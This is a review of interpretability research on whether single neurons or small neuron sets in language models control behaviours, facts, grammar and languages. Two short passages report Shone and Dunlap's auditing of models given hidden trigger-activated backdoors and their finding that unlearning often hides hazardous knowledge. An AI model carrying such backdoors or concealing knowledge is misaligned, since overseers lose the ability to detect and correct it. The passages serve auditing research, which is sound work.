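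Gemma 3 is the clear exception, collapsing at a cosine of about 0.30. Nearly all of the length of its residual stream lies along one dimension, so Liu suggests that a modest push in another direction can outweigh everything else in the stream. But clamping a single Gemma neuron never raised the cosine above 0.19, because the extra normalisation step limits what the layer can write. The text stayed coherent, but the neuron couldn't reach the level at which the language and multiplication neurons take effect in other models. How well a neuron can switch a behaviour therefore depends partly on the architecture, and a failure in Gemma is only weak evidence about whether the neuron would be a good switch elsewhere.

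### One neuron and fifty state capitals

Liu pushed neurons far from their usual activations. Arora and colleagues made smaller changes to a neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

For the Dallas question, the researchers found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. The researchers scaled each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's first choice of answer, generally in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. This is more an illustration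 than a test, because it covers one question and the researchers chose a separate factor for each group.

The better evidence comes from a single neuron in layer 23, which had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation by nine different factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, this could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The switch presumably happens when the factor is near zero, which is close to ablating the neuron.

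The wrong answer "Texas" is the correct intermediate step, so the model still identified the state Dallas is in but failed to give its capital. This fits a neuron that controls which kind of answer the model gives. It also fits one that simply raises the scores of capital cities, so that "Texas" scores highest without the neuron's contribution.

Asking the model which state contains Dallas could help separate these readings. If activating the neuron made the model answer "Austin" instead of "Texas", the neuron could start the step from state to capital as well as support it. Scaling may not work for this test, since the neuron could be nearly inactive on such a question. Clamping the neuron to its value on the original questions would work better.

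### Small sets found by search

There may be no single neuron that can start a task such as translation. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of neurons that can. What they call neurons are individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads at the last token, so the results don't directly concern MLP neurons.

The method compares prompts that contain ten worked examples with prompts that contain none. Given ten English words with their French translations, a model can tell that it should translate the next word. Given only an English word, it can't. For each unit, the researchers add

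s × (average activation with examples − average activation without)

where s is a multiplier for that unit. They start with the units that should help most according to a gradient estimate. They then repeatedly adjust the choice of units and the multipliers to make the right answers more likely.

The repeated adjustment matters because the initial estimates are unreliable. For English to French in Llama 3.2 3B, Ernst and colleagues tested a random sample of the 16 units with the largest predicted benefit, and some lowered the score of the right answer. The effects also didn't grow in proportion to the push, and pairs of units could work best at unequal strengths.

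The tests covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking out the fruit from a list, in three models with three to eight billion parameters. Setting between 1 and 64 units, fewer than 0.1% of those available, was typically enough to make a model perform a task on new prompts without examples. The results often matched those from ten examples in the prompt, and beat an established method that adds a dense vector to the residual stream. With few units, spreading them across layers worked clearly better than taking them all from one layer.

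This is fairly good evidence that a few units can select a task. The added values are the same for every prompt, so they can't contain the French for a particular English word, and the rest of the model has to do the translating.

The ten examples may work through different units. Ernst and colleagues fitted the units and their multipliers to produce the right answers, so the search may have found a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. To test this, researchers could put the examples back in the prompt and hold the selected units at the values they take without examples. If the model could still translate, the examples must also work through other parts of the model. However, on a separate benchmark covering several hundred concepts, related concepts tended to need similar sets of units, which is some evidence that the search picks up part of the model's own organisation.

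In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for activations that keep a model's output the same when the prompt changes. They create variants of a prompt by deleting or replacing words, and record each unit's highest activation across the variants. Then they try clamping units at 6.5 times that value, starting with those that contribute most to the output. They keep a clamp if it increases the share of variants that produce the original output. They stop when the share reaches 90%, then remove any unnecessary clamps.

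In Gemma-2-2B, this took an average of 1.53 units for judging the sentiment of film reviews and 2.82 for completing factual statements. The clamps preserved the output about 92% of the time on both tasks. That percentage partly reflects the stopping rule, so the small number of units is the more interesting result. Clamping the ten units ranked highest by attribution alone preserved the output only 31% of the time for reviews and 50% for factual statements.

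Yu and colleagues also used clamps found on a few Chinese prompts to change the language of the model's output. The model then completed 89.4% of English prompts in Chinese, compared with 60.4% with prompting instead.

The units belong to a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate parts of Gemma with more interpretable components. They are not Gemma's own neurons, so the result doesn't conflict with Liu's finding that a single Gemma neuron has little influence. The clamps also set activations far above any that the search recorded. A clamp that made the model call every film review positive would pass the test for a positive review, even though the model would no longer be judging the review. Yu and colleagues call these sets "sufficient" because they force an output while the rest of the model runs normally, not because they sustain a behaviour when other neurons are ablated.

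### Neurons as steering vectors

Researchers more often change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to the residual stream than by setting neurons. They usually train this vector or compute it from labelled examples. A neuron's write direction is already a vector of the same kind. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the two in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose neurons based on the passages that activate them and what they contribute to the output, with no further training or labels. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

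Their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggests why this works. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to unrelated topics, including the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but in both cases it helps the model produce "John".

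Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because the context determines when and how strongly it writes. Steering applies the neuron's write direction regardless of context. If steering works, the direction has a reliable effect on the model. But other neurons may write in much the same direction, so the test is stronger evidence about the direction than about control by that particular neuron.

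Shone and Dunlap's work on fine-tuning, or further training, is closer to how the model itself uses its neurons. They studied models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find these behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

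Such models are useful test cases because the researchers know which behaviour the training added. The comparison also starts from changes the training made, so it is less likely than a search over pushes to find a neuron the model never uses. A neuron can still change during training without being necessary for the new behaviour.

### A working lever may not be one the model uses

Suppose a model answers in Chinese whenever the signal along some direction exceeds 5. On Chinese prompts, 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.006, for a total of 6. Ablating one of them leaves 5.994, and the model still answers in Chinese. On English prompts, all 1,000 are inactive. But if a researcher clamps one neuron at 1,000 times its usual activation on Chinese prompts, it supplies the full 6 by itself and the model answers in Chinese. The activation test makes this neuron appear to control the language of the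 answer, although it normally supplies only a thousandth of the signal.

Large pushes can also have effects unrelated to those of small ones, so the effect of a large push along a direction may be a poor guide to the effect of a normal one. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a steering vector that produces four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, at four sizes. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but steer it towards an unrelated third task when added together.

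Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, whereas Liu's neurons were already in the model, so their write directions may be less likely to do so. However, a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons, with several doses and both signs for each, can turn up directions that happen to work. It seems unlikely that Qwen3.5-2B has a neuron specifically for calling simple sums impossible. More plausibly, the neuron has some other function, and a strong push along its write direction happens to have this result.

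Researchers can check whether the model itself uses a neuron to control a behaviour by recording the neuron's activation when the behaviour occurs naturally. In the worked example, switching to multiplication required a dose of about 6.3. If the neuron reached that level on ordinary multiplication problems, the intervention would reproduce something the model already does. Liu reports that for most neurons, even those selected as likely controllers, ordinary activations are small compared with the budget. That makes it less likely that these neurons switch the behaviour alone, though they could still contribute alongside other signals.

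The other check is to ablate the neuron on natural prompts where the behaviour already occurs. Combined with activation, this gives four possible results:

| | Activating the neurons starts the behaviour | Activating them does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablating them stops it** | Strong evidence of control, if other abilities survive | The behaviour needs them, but also needs something else |
| **Ablating them does not** | The model may not use this lever, or may have substitutes for it | No evidence of control |

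Arora and colleagues' experiment already provides ablation evidence for the "say a capital" neuron, because it included a scaling factor of zero and used questions that the model normally answers with a capital. There is no evidence yet that the neuron can start the behaviour in other contexts. The evidence for Liu's two neurons comes from changing their activations, and still needs to be complemented by ablation.

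Chinese text in a natural prompt might keep the model writing in Chinese whatever the language neuron's activation, as a Chinese opening did in Liu's experiment. A better test would be to ask in English for an answer in Chinese, with the neuron ablated from the start. If the model answered in English, the neuron would probably be part of how the model chooses its language.

The equivalent test for the multiplication neuron is to ablate it on problems such as "7×5=". If the model answered 12, the sum, that would be strong evidence that the neuron helps select the operation. An answer such as 36 would suggest that it helps calculate the product, as the 28 neurons in the layer before it do for sums. If the model still answered 35, either the neuron has substitutes or the model doesn't normally rely on it to multiply.

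## Facts: changed probabilities and unchanged answers

The "say a capital" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B helps the model name the capitals of many states. An older and stronger claim is that each fact has a few neurons of its own. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) called these "knowledge neurons" and traced facts such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" to an average of about four neurons each.

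Small sets of MLP neurons affect the probability of the right answer to a factual question, but there is much less evidence that they determine which answer the model gives. The expectation that turning off the right few neurons should remove one fact comes from treating an MLP layer as a memory. In this view, a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches certain contexts, and its write direction is the value stored under that key.

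### Finding the neurons for a fact

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, which fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. Their version has 36,864 MLP neurons, none with a built-in gate. They took 27,738 facts and worded each one in several ways, with a blank in place of the answer. For each wording, they used integrated gradients to score the neurons at the blank, raising each activation from zero to its normal value and tracking the probability of the right answer. They kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the top score, then discarded any that passed this threshold on too few wordings. The second step should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular phrase, since grammar and phrasing differ between wordings.

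The sets are small partly because of the method. Dai and colleagues first required a neuron to pass on 70% of the wordings. They then raised or lowered this threshold for each kind of fact until the sets averaged two to five neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, also counted the neurons before this adjustment. In BERT, the average per fact ranged from less than one neuron for some kinds of fact to about 29 for others.

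Dai and colleagues tested the neurons by setting their activations to zero or doubling them. For comparison, they did the same to neurons chosen only by the size of their activations.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
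| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The neurons chosen by attribution clearly contribute to the right answer. They were also more active on web text that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on text that mentioned only Ireland. But two facts of the same kind share more than a quarter of their neurons, so some of these neurons probably relate to capitals in general rather than to Dublin specifically. The percentages describe the probability of the right answer, which can fall by 29% without BERT changing its answer.

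### Rewriting and erasing facts

Dai and colleagues did change answers in another experiment, by editing the neurons' write directions. They subtracted the old answer's vector from each direction and added eight times the new answer's vector. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the intended new answer ranked first in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

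This is weaker evidence for the thesis than it appears. A neuron can produce a new answer only if it is active on the prompt, and most randomly chosen neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge neurons are active when BERT recalls the fact and that a strong signal written through them can change the answer, but not that the old answer depended on them.

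The researchers also tried to erase whole kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, by setting the write directions of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the result with perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the right words. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% for the four kinds of fact they tried to erase, and by 1% to 10% for other facts.

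For birthplaces, however, perplexity was already 1,450 before the edit, or an average probability of about 0.07%. BERT could still have assigned a high probability to some correct birthplaces, but an average this low suggests that there were few correct answers for the edit to remove.

### Moving a probability and changing a choice

Suppose a model has only two candidates for the capital of Ireland, and gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.90 and "Cork" 0.10. If suppressing some neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 29%, it falls to 0.64 and "Cork" rises to 0.36, so the model still answers "Dublin". With two candidates, a 29% fall changes the answer only if the probability of the right word started below about 0.70.

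The size of the fall also depends on how confident the model was. If m is the right word's score minus the wrong word's, the probability of the right word is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Now suppose that a set of neurons always contributes exactly 1 to this margin. Removing the set has very different effects on different questions:

| Margin before | Margin after | P before | P after | Relative change in P | Answer |
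|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −3% | Unchanged |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | −17% | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −39% | Changed |

The neurons contribute the same amount in every row. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of control if the model was nearly undecided, and the neurons can have an effect without changing the answer. Behavioural gating is a claim about what the model does, so researchers testing it need to report how often the answer changes. They should also report the original margins, because otherwise we can't tell whether the neurons had a large effect or the model was nearly undecided.

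### One neuron for "these" and "those"

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, where the right and wrong alternatives are clear. One test sentence is "Carl cures those horses", with "that" as the wrong alternative to "those". The input includes "horses" when BERT fills in the blank, so BERT has to match the determiner to the noun.

Niu and colleagues found one neuron for plural determiners and one for singular ones. The plural neuron, in BERT's tenth layer, appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and for none paired with "this" or "that". The singular neuron, in the next layer, appeared for at least three quarters of the singular pairs and none of the plural ones. Settling on one neuron each was partly a choice, since they excluded another neuron that appeared for about 90% of the singular pairs because it also had strong scores for a few plural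 ones.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural determiners less likely and most singular ones more likely. This effect extended to words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

These shifts seldom changed BERT's choice. The table shows how often it preferred the right determiner on four kinds of sentence.

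| Type of sentence | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Noun directly after the determiner | 100% | 94.8% |
| Noun with an irregular plural | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Adjective before the noun | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective and irregular plural | 97.4% | 95.4% |

The number neurons are therefore not necessary for agreement, even though they affect it in the expected direction. This doesn't rule out control by a somewhat larger set. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also did almost nothing, but the whole set mattered a great deal.

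For facts, Niu and colleagues cite reliability scores from *Editing Large Language Models*, in which Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023) evaluated several ways of editing a model. Reliability is the share of edits that make the model give the intended new answer. For knowledge-neuron edits, it ranged from 1.66% to 47.86% across two models and two sets of facts. These scores show that the method is a poor way to control what a model states as fact. They don't measure how often the old answer survived, because making a model give a specific new answer is harder than making it lose the old one.

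### Grammar or word statistics

Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. English grammar allows "scattered" before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but people use it more often with plurals. The effects on words such as "any", "all" and "unified" were similar but smaller. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, and that what they store shouldn't be called "knowledge" of either grammar or facts.

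The evidence supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. A neuron that perfectly represented "the noun is plural" should still make "scattered" more likely, because a plural noun makes that word a better guess. The result does rule out a neuron that affects only the words that grammar requires to be plural. Whether the remaining pattern counts as knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined, and has little bearing on how much the neuron controls.

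Niu and colleagues also argue that facts and grammar may depend on the same mechanism, since the search finds neurons for both in BERT's top layers and with similar consistency. They measure consistency across n prompts as

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

Each prompt gives a list of attribution scores, scaled to length 1, and σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix made from these lists. Its square is n if all the lists are identical and 1 if they are all at right angles, so R² runs from 0 to 1. In BERT, R² was between 0.55 and 0.67 for agreement between determiners and nouns, and between 0.21 and 0.87 for different kinds of fact. A high value means that the same pattern of scores recurs across prompts, but the pattern may involve many neurons. For example, a pattern spread evenly over 1,000 neurons would give an R² of 1 if it were the same for every prompt.

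### Other choices and other models

The search returned many more neurons when BERT had to choose the noun to match the determiner, as in "that grocery store" or "that grocery stores". It found around 30 for singular nouns and around 30 for plural ones, possibly because this choice involves many different nouns, while the earlier one involved only four determiners.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 read only from left to right, so they can't use a later noun to choose an earlier determiner. Niu and colleagues tested them on verb agreement instead. In GPT-2, suppressing five neurons made singular verbs less likely and hardly affected plural ones, while suppressing ten others had a stronger effect on plural verbs. The effects were weaker in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Niu and colleagues suggest that each neuron matters less in a larger model. But they also suppressed fewer neurons in LLaMA-2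 (one for singular verbs and three for plural ones in the basic test), which could also explain the weaker effects.

Larger sets can have much larger effects, as the roughly 200 agreement neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did.

### Editing weights is a different test

Niu and colleagues also tested Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of an MLP layer. ROME changed the targeted answer in 96% to 100% of cases in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. The edits were much less successful when the researchers reversed the statement or used a synonym. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain".

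These results suggest that ROME changes a link between particular words but not the model's other ways of expressing the fact. They don't show whether a few neurons control a fact, because ROME changes weights across a whole matrix instead of in a few chosen neurons.

### Could backups explain the unchanged answers?

Defenders of knowledge neurons can reply that models store facts redundantly. If several sets of neurons can each produce "Dublin", suppressing one set will not change the answer, even though the fact depends on a fairly small number of neurons overall.

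*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports a related phenomenon, which it calls "degenerate knowledge neurons", after a term from biology. These are subsets of a fact's knowledge neurons whose functions partly overlap. Each subset also does something the others don't, so deleting one still removes some function. The paper argues that the overlap makes recall more robust, and reports that these neurons can help a model detect false statements.

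This kind of overlap could explain why suppressing part of a set has little effect. It can't explain why an answer stays the same when the whole set is suppressed. The search for degenerate neurons selects them from the fact's knowledge neurons, so suppressing all of the knowledge neurons suppresses the overlapping subsets too. Any backups that preserve the answer would have to be outside the set.

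Dai and colleagues' method could have missed such neurons, because integrated gradients gives a score of zero to neurons that can fully replace each other if it changes them one at a time. The search took only about 13 seconds per fact, so the researchers probably changed many neurons together, which would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

An answer can also survive without any backups. Suppose the right answer leads the only other candidate by 4 logits, with four neurons contributing 0.5 each and forty others contributing 0.05 each. Removing the top four halves the lead, and the right answer's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so it still wins. The two answers become equally likely only when the other forty are removed as well.

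Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the remaining neurons before and after removing the first four, as Gong and colleagues did for attention heads. Backups would contribute more after the removal, while the forty small contributors would still contribute 0.05 each. In both cases, more than four neurons control the answer. Dai and colleagues allowed for this, noting that more widely distributed facts would require changes to more neurons.

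### Many neurons, mostly related to the fact

More recently, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the answer itself changed, and found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read the fact from individual neurons even though it is spread across many. Shone and Dunlap describe recall as following several paths, which could back each other up, contribute in parallel, or do some of both.

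This makes it unlikely that a handful of neurons controls a typical fact. There may be exceptions, particularly among facts a model barely knows, where the margin is small enough that a few neurons could reverse it.

It also means that the neurons involved in recalling one fact are probably also involved in recalling others. Turning off the neuron that helps Llama produce "John", for example, would probably weaken its recall of the Gospel author and the password-cracking tool, and perhaps of many other facts with the same answer. A neuron that represents Ireland would presumably affect answers about the country's language and currency as well as its capital.

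Small sets of neurons may have more control over the kind of fact a model states than over the specific fact. For instance, the "say a capital" neuron appears to affect whether the model names a capital, while other parts of the model determine which one.

A model can also stop giving an answer that it still stores. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism they compare to a backdoor. If they are right, the neurons that control whether a model outputs a whole class of facts can be separate from the neurons that store those facts, and could in principle be far fewer.

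## Evidence on specificity: what else changes when the neurons are removed

If a model stops making verbs agree with their subjects after researchers ablate some neurons, only results from other tasks can show whether those neurons control agreement or support a broader ability. Researchers now have good evidence that some neurons matter mainly for one broad kind of task, such as grammar or formal reasoning, but much less evidence that any serve a single narrow behaviour.

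### Cross-task ablation

The basic test of specificity is to ablate the neurons found for task A, then measure performance on tasks A, B, C and D. To get the net damage, researchers subtract the damage from ablating the same number of random neurons, as Li and Subramani did with circuits.

Suppose researchers have found 100 neurons for verb agreement. These invented figures show the percentage of correct answers under different possible outcomes. Guessing would score 50% on the two agreement tasks.

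| | Verb agreement | "This" or "these" | Addition | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95 | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| 100 random neurons ablated | 94 | 93 | 91 | 89 |
| Chosen neurons ablated: specific | 55 | 92 | 91 | 88 |
| Chosen neurons ablated: domain-wide | 55 | 58 | 90 | 88 |
| Chosen neurons ablated: general damage | 55 | 54 | 12 | 9 |

The net damage to verb agreement is 39 points in each of the last three rows, so measuring only verb agreement wouldn't distinguish them. Testing sums and capitals as well would reveal general damage, but distinguishing specific damage from domain-wide damage requires testing a closely related task.

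A result can also look specific because one task is easier to disrupt than the other. If a model gives the right verb only slightly more probability than the wrong one, but gives correct sums nearly all the probability, mild general damage could ruin agreement and spare addition. Researchers can check for this by also ablating the addition neurons. If that ruins addition and spares agreement, a difference in fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries.

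### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this design to 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons by a gradient-based attribution score. They then ablated those neurons while the model did each of the other tasks, which gives 46 × 45 = 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

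| Neurons chosen for a task in | Average drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Average drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.46% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is strong evidence for specialisation at the level of a domain, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The study reports no random-neuron control, but removing neurons from other domains serves much the same purpose. This is arguably a stricter comparison, since each set matters for something. Even so, removing these neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.38% on average.

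The 20.4% figure is also evidence against specificity. If the neurons found for each language task served only that task, ablating them should not have affected performance on the other seven.

This result doesn't rule out narrow neurons. Each set contained between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model, and the sets for two language tasks typically shared only about 18% of their neurons. A few neurons devoted to one task could be in the same set as many general ones. Researchers could check this by ablating only the neurons that no other task shares.

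The choice of language tasks matters too. Five of the eight depend on whether a noun is singular or plural, and these account for 20 of the 56 ordered pairs of language tasks. If accuracy fell by 50% on those pairs and by 4% on the rest, the average drop would still be 20.4%. Removing neurons for grammatical number could therefore produce most of the effect, even if those neurons aren't general language neurons. Han and colleagues also left out each set's effect on its own task, so their averages don't show whether removing the neurons for verb agreement harms verb agreement more than related tasks.

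The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation. In the main experiment, the researchers used resample ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on a version of the problem that has a different answer, such as "86 + 16" instead of "86 + 15". This pushes the model towards the wrong answer but leaves constant signals in place, so it could miss general damage. When they instead set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, the drop was 8.5% instead of 19.6% within language, and 0.7% instead of 0.4% in other domains. The separation between domains is real, but the language neurons are less essential than the 19.6% drop suggests.

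Larger sets were also less specific. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons did about 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. With the top 5%, the ratio was 2.6.

### When beating random neurons isn't enough

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain, looking for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. In ten models, ablating the most selective 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. With the most selective 1% ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool" over and over, but it finished the sentence normally when random units were ablated instead.

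These units pass the random-neuron test, but that doesn't make them specific to language tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a model without them can't understand its input, so it fails any task given in words. When they searched for reasoning units by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic, they found evidence of specialisation in only three of ten models. A similar search for units that track other people's beliefs succeeded in four.

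These results probably differ from Han and colleagues' partly because the two studies examined different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. Zeroing one of these numbers is a much blunter intervention because it erases what every earlier layer has added to it. The searches also had different targets: AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonsense, which can pick out anything involved in reading, whereas Han and colleagues looked for neurons that help to choose between two answers at the end of a prompt.

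For *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models on English and one of 15 other languages, then located units that respond more to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Ablating these units inside the attention and MLP components lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. In the residual stream, ablating the selected units did almost no more damage than ablating random ones. The researchers conclude that residual-stream ablation degraded performance indiscriminately.

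In one exception, ablating the chosen numbers in the residual stream lowered the score by nearly 5% when a translation of the sentence came first. Issam and colleagues suggest that the translation shifts grammatical processing to the last layers, where no later layers can compensate for the ablation. Their models had only 12 layers, so these results don't overturn those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, but they do show why every type of unit needs its own random control. The grammar test can't establish specificity by itself, because the same units might matter just as much for something it doesn't measure.

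### Which grammar tasks share units

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared much narrower tasks. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they identified the 1% of residual-stream units in each of seven models that best separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. Ablating those units lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units.

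On average, the sets for agreement of verbs, determiners and words such as "herself" shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with the sets for other areas of grammar. A unit found with a verb-agreement test may therefore be involved in other types of agreement too.

Other phenomena shared far fewer units. The sets for different rules about quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some", barely overlapped, and the same was true of the sets for different irregular forms. Each set was nonetheless stable across the two halves of the sentences. These sets are good candidates for narrow specificity, but two sets with no units in common could still affect the same behaviours. A stronger test is to ablate one set and measure the effect on the other phenomena.

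### Neurons for particular languages

Multilingual models offer a convenient test of specificity, because researchers can ask the same questions in several languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron was active on text in each language. They converted these frequencies into shares that add up to 1 and calculated

entropy = −(sum over languages of share × log(share))

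A low entropy means that a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. With four languages, a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.40, while one that is equally active in all four languages has an entropy of 1.39.

The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those rarely active in any language. This gave about 23,000 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10.

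| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Compared with removing random neurons, removing each set in the table did the most harm to that set's own language, except that removing the Spanish set lowered the French score by more (1.65) than the Spanish score (1.34). The selection method allows this because a neuron active on 60% of both French and Spanish tokens, and on 2% of tokens in other languages, still has a fairly low entropy of 0.84. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method counts such a neuron as specific to both languages. The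 choice of neurons also depends heavily on the cut-offs, according to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025).

Later work reached mixed conclusions. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared the entropy method with their own, which traces the model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it. They tested LLaMA-2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after they set the neurons for Vietnamese to zero.

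| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Vietnamese, by entropy | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, by contribution to the output | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

The neurons that the entropy method selected mattered less than random ones. This suggests that these neurons aren't needed for all use of the language. It doesn't directly contradict Tang and colleagues, because choosing a letter requires much less command of a language than writing in it.

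Removing Le and Li's own neurons had a larger effect, but these neurons were less specific than the name "language-specific" implies. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy in Vietnamese by 14.9 points, to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered accuracy in English by 10.6 points. Removing the Chinese set lowered accuracy more in Vietnamese than in Chinese. Le and Li therefore describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive.

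*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) provides the clearest confirmation. The researchers measured how well three models predict English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each kind of text, they removed the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in it, and compared the effect with that of removing random neurons. In Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons made the correct Chinese tokens more than 5,000 times less likely on average, but English tokens only about 1% less likely. Across all three models, the average effect on the other kinds of text was close to zero.

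Armstrong and colleagues first excluded the 0.1% of neurons that are most active overall, since removing those harms everything. This is reasonable in a search for language neurons, but it makes the result a little cleaner by excluding an obvious source of general damage from the test. The sets are also large, at about 9,200 neurons in Mistral-7B.

The choice of comparison task can change the conclusion about specificity, as it did for the code neurons. They looked highly specific until the researchers tested the models on 150 school maths problems written in English. Removing the code neurons left accuracy on these problems 16 to 24 points lower than removing random neurons did. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that code and arithmetic share neurons.

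The same method found no comparable separation between school subjects. When averaged over the subjects in each model, the damage from removing a subject's neurons was at most 2.4 times as large for that subject as for others. This is weaker evidence against subject neurons than it appears, because the method chose neurons by their activity, and a neuron can matter for biology without being more active on biology questions.

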